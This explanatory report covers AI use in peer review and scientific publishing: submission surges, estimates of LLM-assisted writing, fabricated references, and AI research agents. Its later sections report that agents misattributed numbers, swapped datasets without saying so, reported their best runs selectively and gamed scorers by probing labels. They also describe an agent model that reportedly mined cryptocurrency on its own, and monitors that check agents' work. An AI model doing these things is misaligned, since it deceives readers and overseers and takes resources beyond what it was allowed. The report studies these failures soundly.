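For its 2026 meeting, ICML assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned all use of language models or to one that allowed limited help, then surveyed them anonymously. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. A survey can reveal uses that no detector can, such as using a model to judge a paper and then writing the review by hand. But only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, and some of them presumably hid their use even though the survey was anonymous.

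Enforcement finds far fewer cases. ICML established that 398 reviewers had broken its rules on language models, and it desk-rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. These figures count only proven cases, so they are a minimum rather than a rate of use.

The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). A detector would flag these reviews as well as undisclosed AI reviews.

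### What the growth in submissions shows

People often cite the number of new papers as evidence of how much models are writing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts of monthly submissions: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did.

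Submissions rose most steeply in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, where they grew more than sixfold in two years (Avasthi, 2026). Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, a much larger category.

AI tools are a likely cause of the increase in papers after 2024. Boboris says that they are helping to drive it by making parts of research faster and easier, but this is a claim about research as a whole, not about who writes the text. Much of the growth in machine learning research also came before AI systems could play a substantive part in it, according to ICLR's post on its 2027 submission rules. Authors also choose their own category, so some of the rise in cs.AI may come from people in other fields who now write about chatbots.

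arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month in which it limited everyone to two, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If arXiv enforced the limit strictly, at least 21,000 different people submitted something, so a few people flooding the server can't fully explain the total. This is consistent with what Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault, which is that a relatively small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers. Those authors take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, but the total would be high even without them.

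The counts show even less about quality. They include papers that moderators later rejected. arXiv reports more thin papers, more studies split across several articles and more "dense, AI-written papers", but it has not published how many there are of each. Avasthi objects that faster output isn't bad science in itself, since a person with agents running analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi wrote the post making this argument with AI help, dictating grievances to Claude, having it organise them, and revising the draft wherever they disagreed.

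ICLR has better evidence on quality, though it concerns inexperience more than AI. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. (A quarter would be about 980 papers, but ICLR's retrospective reports only 779 desk rejections, so the organisers either rounded up or counted from a wider pool.) The organisers say that many of these papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but that many were excellent.

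Reviewers are under pressure, whatever is causing the rise in submissions. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, according to an unofficial figure posted by the researcher Hiemstra (2026), compared with 19,525 the year before. If the figure is right, submissions roughly tripled even though ICLR had just limited how many papers an author could submit.

### Why published estimates differ so widely

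*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers had help from a language model by December 2025. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) puts the share at just over 10% for papers published in 2024, across all fields. A year's growth explains only part of the gap, because the first paper's estimate for 2024 is 52%.

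Both start from words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT appeared. Holzwarth and colleagues used 379 of them, including "potential" and "delves", and 1.2 million papers. For each word they measured q, the share of texts that contain it at least once. They then extended the trend from 2018–2022 to get p, the share that would contain it if nobody used a model. This gives a minimum for the share of AI-assisted texts:

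share ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

The word "these", for instance, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the old trend. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained it, at least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67) must have been AI-assisted. With a large set of words, almost every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one, so the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

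Those simulations assumed that the prediction for human writing was correct, which is the weak point. As an invented example, suppose the old trend predicted that 20% of papers would contain none of the words, but only 2.2% do. The estimate is then 1 − 2.2/20, or 89%. If people had meanwhile picked up the words from reading AI text, so that only 10% of papers written without a model would lack them, the same data would give 78%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that some authors now avoid these words on purpose, which lowers the estimate. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers reported using a model for writing in mid-2025. It therefore seems safe to put the share well above half, even if 89% is too precise.

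Gray deliberately used a conservative method. He counted papers with at least two of eight marker words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", and subtracted the number expected if use of these words had kept growing at its fastest pre-ChatGPT rate. The surplus was 12% of the papers published in 2024. A control with the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" produced a surplus of only 0.6%, so the effect is real. But the method misses every AI-assisted paper that lacks the marker words or would have contained them anyway, so 12% is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

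Mixture estimates, like those of Sharma and colleagues, vary with the sample of model-written text they start from. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies of computer science abstracts posted on arXiv in early 2024: Geng and Trotta estimated 35%, and Liang and colleagues estimated 18%.

The estimates differ mainly in what they count as model-written. The 89% includes any paper with a trace of AI-assisted wording, even if a model only smoothed one paragraph, so longer papers are more likely to be counted. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested random 255-word passages, the share fell to 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Most of those papers could still be classified as mostly human-written by the measure Pangram used at ICLR.

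| Texts | What counts as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Any AI-assisted wording in the paper | 89% |
| Biomedical methods sections, December 2025 | Any AI-assisted wording in a 255-word passage | 32% |
| Papers in all fields, 2024 | Surplus of papers with two marker words | 12% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | More than half of the text flagged | 9% |
| ICLR 2026 reviews | Whole review classified as AI-generated | 21% |
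| Workshop reviews, 2026 | Every passage flagged | 17% |
| ICML 2026 reviewers under a ban | Reviewer admits using a model | 22.5% |

In 2025, an estimated 85% of biomedical papers with first authors in South Korea were AI-assisted, compared with 28% of those with first authors in Britain. The estimate was 37% across all the mainly English-speaking countries and 72% across the rest of the world. Much of the AI use counted in the 89% is therefore probably help with English, which doesn't affect whether the findings are sound.

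## What goes wrong in model-written papers

Some errors in model-written papers, such as citations of works that don't exist, take a minute to find. Others don't show in the paper, so a reader would need the experiment's code and logs to find them. Researchers made most of these errors long before language models existed, so a model's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with.

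### Fabricated references

*GhostCite* (2026) explains that a model writing a reference from memory combines real author names, a plausible title and a well-known venue, so the result may describe a paper that doesn't exist. If the author doesn't check the reference, it ends up in the bibliography.

The largest attempt to count fabricated references is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal papers. The team searched for each title in two large databases, then tried Google Scholar for the ones they couldn't match. Some real works also fail this test, for instance because a program misread the title, so the team took the failure rate before ChatGPT as the background and counted only the excess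 as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of their estimate for August came from PubMed Central, so most of the fabrications were in journal papers, not preprints. The PubMed Central estimate is based on a 10% sample of the archive's papers.

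Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, found far fewer fabricated references in the same archive. They found at least one in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the whole period they found 4,046 fabricated references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone. Zhao's estimate is equivalent to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers for that month, compared with Topaz's 51 for the last quarter of 2025.

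The methods probably explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications are probably in that 23%, as a commenter argued under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material. Zhao's method could overcount, because the excess would also grow if authors began citing more real works missing from the databases. Both teams found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, which makes the trend fairly credible, but the level is uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

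Audits of this kind can go badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced, but withdrew the claim in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the program had extracted the references from PDF files, where identifiers often ran into the text that followed, and had mistaken fragments of tables for references. İlter then took the bibliographies from the surveys' source files and checked the doubtful entries by hand. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, and none of those 13 was among the 939 that the first audit had flagged.

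İlter's surveys are closer to AI safety than the biomedical papers are, and their fabrication rate is less than half of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. However, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys, so one more careless author in the sample could have changed the rate considerably.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which mix details of a real work with invented ones. One cited the real paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv number, but gave it invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only looks up the number would accept this reference. A better check compares the title, authors and identifier against a single database record, and a person then looks at any mismatch.

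The best-known count of fabricated references at a machine learning conference comes from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and listed 100 fabricated references. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, about 1% either way. At least 13 of the 100 references were in a single paper, and a few listed authors called "John Doe" or "Firstname Lastname". Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and most of the rest as references to real works with some details wrong.

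The Decoder's *over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top ai conference* notes that GPTZero was also using the analysis to promote its product. The individual cases are easy to verify because the company published each reference with an explanation, but its software's flags deserve less trust when no one has checked them. According to GPTZero (2026), the tool flagged 90 of 300 ICLR submissions, and people confirmed a fabricated reference in only 50 of those. In an audit of three language-processing conferences, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

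Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some references that the databases couldn't match are real, and an editor would have no reason to remove those. The result is still plausible, given that 76.7% of reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they do not check references thoroughly.

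A fabricated reference proves that the author never read the work it names, but not that the experiments are wrong. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes by people who hadn't checked a model's output. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, which would make it hard to trust anything else the authors wrote.

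### Real references that do not support the claim

A paper can also cite a real work that doesn't support the claim it's cited for. To find this error, someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

People make this mistake often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 such claims in medical writing against their sources. It found that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One paper made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. The checked papers dated from 1984 to 2022, so they were written with almost no help from chatbots. The error rate did not improve over time.

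If the 8.0% rate of serious misrepresentation held on arXiv, it would be about twenty times the rate of fabricated references there. This ratio is very rough because it mixes medicine with other fields, but it suggests that a bibliography whose references all exist is much weaker evidence of care than it looks.

Models make the same mistake, perhaps at a similar rate. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had three models answer open biomedical questions with citations, then asked two AI judges whether each cited paper supported the claim. Nearly all the papers existed, but one judge found that 15.9% did not support the claim, and the other found 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they probably rejected some claims that the full paper would have supported. By the second judge's count, the rate was 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4 and 64.9% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 cited only 97 real papers.

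GLM-5.1 was the first of those judges, and it rejected 56.7% of its own citations, so bias against other models' citations does not fully explain the high figure. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

### Results that do not match the experiments

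A model can also misdescribe the study it is writing up. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) gave coding agents an overview of an existing paper's research, had them write the paper, and compared the result with the original. The researchers examined 97 passages that their automatic evaluation had labelled as major contradictions, and agreed with the label in 96% of cases. A reader could find these errors by comparing the text with the study's records, but readers of an ordinary preprint seldom have those records.

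*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents that ran the experiments as well. It gave each agent a recent paper in a field such as quantum computing or materials science and asked for a follow-up study. Nine agents attempted 15 problems each, which produced 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra then audited every paper against the agent's code and files. Only 21 papers passed the integrity audit, and none passed the later checks of completeness and scientific merit as well. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, give the results for each agent:

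| Agent | Papers passing the audit, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The pass rate makes the papers look worse than the last column does, because each paper had to meet all of about 18 criteria to pass. Opus 5.5 met nine-tenths of the criteria, yet 11 of its 15 papers failed. The top agent also judged the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 audit 30 of them instead, it ranked the agents' vendors in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rate, though 30 papers is a small sample.

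MLR-Bench, an earlier test that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected. To separate fabricated results from invalid ones, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agents' files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. The audit also found almost no overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code.

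Misattributed numbers are harder to catch than invented ones. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker. It finds every place where a reported number occurs in the result files and scores each place by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It then does the same for up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy's score. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of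 the rest were also traceable. An uncertified number is therefore a reason to look at the files, but treating it as false would reject more good numbers than bad ones.

### Flaws in research that AI systems do alone

A paper can report every number accurately and still mislead if the study was unsound. This risk grows when no person designed the study or watched it run.

In 2025, a workshop at ICLR accepted a paper written by the AI Scientist, a fully automated research system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the system's developers, calls it the first AI-authored manuscript to pass review at a major machine learning workshop. The developers did not publish it because they did not want to set a precedent, and they concede that the system did not consistently meet even workshop standards.

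*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested the second version of the AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, for four common flaws. The researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They knew the right answers, and neither system could have seen the task in its training data.

The researchers tested for data leakage, which means letting a method learn from the data later used to test it, by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. The AI Scientist exceeded this limit in 5 of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. When the researchers read the code, they found that the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller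 sample or with made-up data, and had not looked at the test labels. The final paper sometimes didn't mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of its 20 runs. Readers would see a high score on a benchmark that the system had not used as instructed.

In the second test, the systems had to choose 4 of 20 benchmarks. When the AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but in 82.4% of runs it took the first four on the list, which has little scientific justification.

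The researchers also gave each system two equally valid metrics and arranged the data so that one would look better. Neither system consistently picked the better-looking metric. The order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory's choice, and the AI Scientist sometimes substituted a metric nobody had asked for.

The clearest flaw was reporting the best run. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a lab tests each on 500 questions. Chance will spread the scores by about two percentage points in either direction, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. A paper that reports only that score shows an improvement that doesn't exist. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each one five candidate studies, then reversed their test scores so that the study with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist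 never chose that study before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

Both systems are old, and the AI Scientist used o3-mini for its code. But newer agents still seem to report selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen corrected for selection that the task did not allow.

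Luo and colleagues also measured whether an auditor could find these flaws. They planted some of the flaws by hand and gave an AI classifier equal numbers of flawed and sound projects. The classifier was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and logs. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but with only the paper it still couldn't detect flaws that the paper leaves out.

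Even with the logs, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the classifier's flags would be correct, so a person would still need to check each flagged project.

Some newer systems do keep the records needed for such an audit. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated system that produced 166 machine learning papers and preserved the proposal, code, logs and results for each. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and the developers call the output "reviewable and occasionally strong". According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), the first 100 papers took 228 hours and cost an average of $1,040 each. At about one paper every two hours, people could not audit them all as fast as the system wrote them.

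### Human error, and what models help with

Nobody seems to have put human-written papers through the same audit as the agents' papers in *Into the Unknown*. Many would probably fail, because a single number taken from an old results file is enough to fail a paper, and research groups don't always keep their files well organized.

The closest comparable figure for human-written papers comes from psychology. A program called statcheck recalculates a paper's p-values from the other statistics it reports. Nuijten and colleagues ran it on about 250,000 p-values in 2016 and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers (cited in Alfaqeeh et al.). Many of these are probably typing or rounding errors that don't affect the conclusion. Even so, errors are common enough in human-written papers that a wrong number is not much evidence that a model wrote the paper.

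Invalid references are not new either. *GhostCite* found them in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of papers from 2025. Models may also have produced some of the earlier ones, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but careless copying probably caused many of them.

The evidence that models help people write more papers is stronger than the evidence that they help people write better ones. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained fabricated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but had caught up by 2025. The increase is partly due to how the study selected them, since anyone with a recent paper containing a fabricated reference must have published recently. Kusumegi and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Zhao audit, linked model use to higher output too, and found that complex prose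 is an unreliable sign of quality. Readers therefore have more papers to choose from, and more of them are by people without a track record.

Models can also find mistakes, especially when a person checks what they report. Claude helped İlter prepare verdicts on the 326 most doubtful references. İlter then reviewed the verdicts, but nobody repeated the work independently. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, an AI assistant helped find four human labels that broke the study's written rules, and the annotator corrected them. The same researchers compared their checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised more of the numbers that had a genuine source but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both, because the checker is more reliable when it approves a number and the model can recognise many genuinely sourced numbers that the checker misses.

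## Model-written research on AI safety, and how far it can be checked

In June 2025 a short reply to a much-discussed Apple paper appeared on arXiv. Its first author was "C. Opus", a pen name for Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The other was Alex Lawsen, whom Kellogg (2025) describes as a non-researcher in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*. Many people shared the reply as a serious rebuttal. Lawsen then explained that it was a joke, although one of its main points was right.

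### What the joke got right and wrong

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave language models puzzles of increasing size. Models that reason at length before answering beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. Sceptics took this as evidence that language models cannot really reason. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the zero scores on the design of the experiments.

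The correct point concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. In Apple's version the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Models had scored zero for failing to solve these impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and gives the general rule that a boat with k seats, where k is three or less, can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across, so three seats allow five pairs. A later version of the Apple paper uses fewer than six pairs. The mistake doesn't affect the scores on smaller, solvable puzzles.

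The reply was wrong about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of N disks one at a time and needs at least 2^N − 1 moves. It argued that models failed because they reached their limit on output length. The original calculation assumed that a model repeats its whole list of moves at every step, using 10 tokens (pieces of words) per move. That totals about 5 × (2^N)² tokens, which reaches the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. This seemed to fit the results, because most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks.

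In practice, models write the list once, which takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. Eight disks need 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, and a model would not reach the limit until 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation within a week and replaced it with a different argument, that models stop before reaching the limit because the list is getting long. The conclusion stayed the same even though the argument for it had changed, which gives readers a reason to be suspicious of it.

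Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy" without giving a figure or running many trials. Whether this answers Apple is open to interpretation. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the evaluator METR argued that a model that can write the program functionally understands the puzzle. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could know it and still be unable to carry out the steps.

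According to a footnote in the corrected version, Claude's draft had the right assumption about how the list grows, and a human who read the draft suggested the wrong one. Lawsen's account is the only evidence for this. The corrected version still cites the Apple paper under an arXiv number from January 2025, months before that paper existed. İlter found the same kind of chimeric reference in surveys of language model research.

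Lawsen told readers afterwards that the paper was full of errors and that its spread had been "kind of scary". In a passage that Kellogg reproduces, Lawsen recalls a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The passage describes his satire as "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complains that people went on sharing the paper as a real rebuttal after Lawsen's admission. He also concludes that the Apple paper is basically correct, but his post never mentions the impossible puzzles. Some readers therefore believed the satire's errors because it looked serious, and its correct point about the impossible puzzles was easy to miss once people knew it was a joke.

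### A rogue model, in a passage that reads as AI-written

The other case is harder to resolve. A technical report on ROME, an agent model built by a team at Alibaba, is mostly about training methods, but one passage describes an incident in which a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. According to the report, the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and traced the traffic to the model. The model had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks included instructions to do either. If this is accurate, it is an unusually clear example of a model acquiring resources on its own.

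An employee of Pangram ran the report through the company's detector, which classified most of it as human-written but the story of the rogue model as AI-written. One sceptic replied that such detectors are worthless, and got Pangram to flag a human-written paragraph that opened with a stock chatbot phrase. This was a poor test, since the phrase is strong evidence of a chatbot. Another reader had thought the story of the rogue model sounded like a language model before hearing the result.

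A model probably did write the flagged sentences. The same detector passed most of the report, so the team's usual style can't easily explain the flag, although scores are less reliable for a short passage than for a whole document. But the flag is little help in judging whether the incident happened, because several explanations would produce the same score. The team may have given a model accurate notes and asked for good English, the model may have added details to thin notes, or somebody may have wanted a better story.

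The attribution to the model is also open to doubt, because intruders often break into cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. It depends entirely on how well the team matched the alerts to its records. To check this, outsiders would need the alerts, the commands the model ran and the address it connected to, even if a person had written every word. Until outsiders have these, the passage rests on the word of its named authors, whom readers can ask to defend it.

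### Which claims can be checked without trusting the author

Anyone can check the River Crossing claim. With six pairs there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A short program can search them all in under a second, and the result doesn't depend on whether Claude, Lawsen or a mathematician made the claim. Nobody outside Alibaba can run a similar check on the rogue model. AI safety claims vary a great deal in how easily outsiders can check them, and it is useful to rank them on that basis.

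Machine-checked proofs need the least trust. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The reader still has to check that the theorem matches the paper's description of it. A paper might prove that an overseer catches every deceptive answer, but define a deceptive answer as one that contradicts a particular database. The proof could be correct without covering lies about subjects outside the database. Few safety claims are proved this way, because nobody has good formal definitions of words like "honest".

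Outsiders can rerun experiments that use released code and open models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, released the environment, datasets and baselines for a study in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents' whole search cost about $18,000, but outsiders can test the methods the agents found for much less, because a single training run on the small open models takes less than two hours. Rerunning an experiment can confirm the score but doesn't show what the score means. On one coding task, the agents were supposed to learn from a weaker model's judgements, but they got the answers directly by writing and running tests on the code. A rerun would reproduce that high score, so someone has to read the code or try the method on new problems to find out what produced it.

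Readers must take more on trust when experiments use closed models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. Outsiders can't obtain these, but the paper also applies its method to gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. Another laboratory could repeat that part, and matching results would make the o3 findings more believable but would not verify them.

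Interpretive and conceptual arguments are the hardest to check because a reader has no code or experiment to run. Even mathematical notation does little to keep bad arguments from being published. *Theoretical Physics Slop* recounts how the journal Physics Letters B published an article based on an idea from GPT-5, which the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim then examined and judged to be nonsense. Oppenheim thinks such papers pass review because they look technically correct. Many of the most important questions in AI safety, such as whether a test measures honesty at all, are interpretive or conceptual.

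### How a wrong claim about a deception probe could survive

Most papers mix these kinds of claim, often within a sentence. Take an invented paper which reports that a probe detects deception in a language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the researchers fit to labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Suppose that they have 1,000 answers. In 500 cases the instructions told the model to lie and it did, and in the other 500 there was no such instruction and it told the truth. They fit the probe on 800 answers, and it classifies 98% of the remaining 200 correctly. A language model then drafts the paper.

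The paper could pass every check so far even if its probe detects only the instruction to lie, and not the lie itself. The references exist, the reported 98% matches the logs, and rerunning the released code gives 98% again. In this dataset the instruction and the lie always occur together, so neither a rerun nor a fresh sample of the same kind can show which one the probe detects. The researchers would need cases in which the model was told to lie and refused, and cases in which it lied without being told to. A probe that detects only the instruction would get all of these wrong.

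Even if it gets them right, there is still the question of what counts as deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* defines it as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. By that definition, a false answer alone doesn't show deception, because it might be an honest mistake. Researchers can ask the same question without pressure to find out what the model believes, but this gives them only another answer from the same model.

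A stronger test than measuring accuracy is to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes, because a change shows that the model uses the representation. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. Pushing its activations away from a representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, a representation of "I have been told to lie" would also affect behaviour, and outsiders can't repeat the work on a closed model.

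The numbers in the invented paper are all correct, but the words "detects deception" are wrong. Someone who had built the dataset by hand might remember that the lies were instructed and write "detects instructed lying" instead. A model that saw only a results table and a project title would have no reason to make that distinction. A reader can catch the error only by thinking about which examples are missing, and fluent prose doesn't draw attention to those.

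### What happened when AI agents did alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic published several studies in which its models did the research, on tasks that a computer can score. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human involvement, reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks.

In April, Wen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

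PGR = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

For instance, if the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and a model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a PGR of 0.5 means 70% accuracy. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

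The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, and the agents could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Wen and colleagues admit that these unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 partly reflects picking what happened to score well. The best method did carry over to mathematics and coding, but a different one worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

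The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could change a single prediction and resubmit. If the score went up, the new answer was right, so the agent could learn the correct labels one at a time. Agents noticed too that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the weak model's supervision. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat.

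Chen and colleagues built much stricter controls into an August study. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Before training a model, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" describing its method. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change its reasons to suit the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected the mini-paper if it differed from the code or left out something important. The second check targets the mismatch between paper and experiment that is common in model-written research.

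The best methods improved scores on all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

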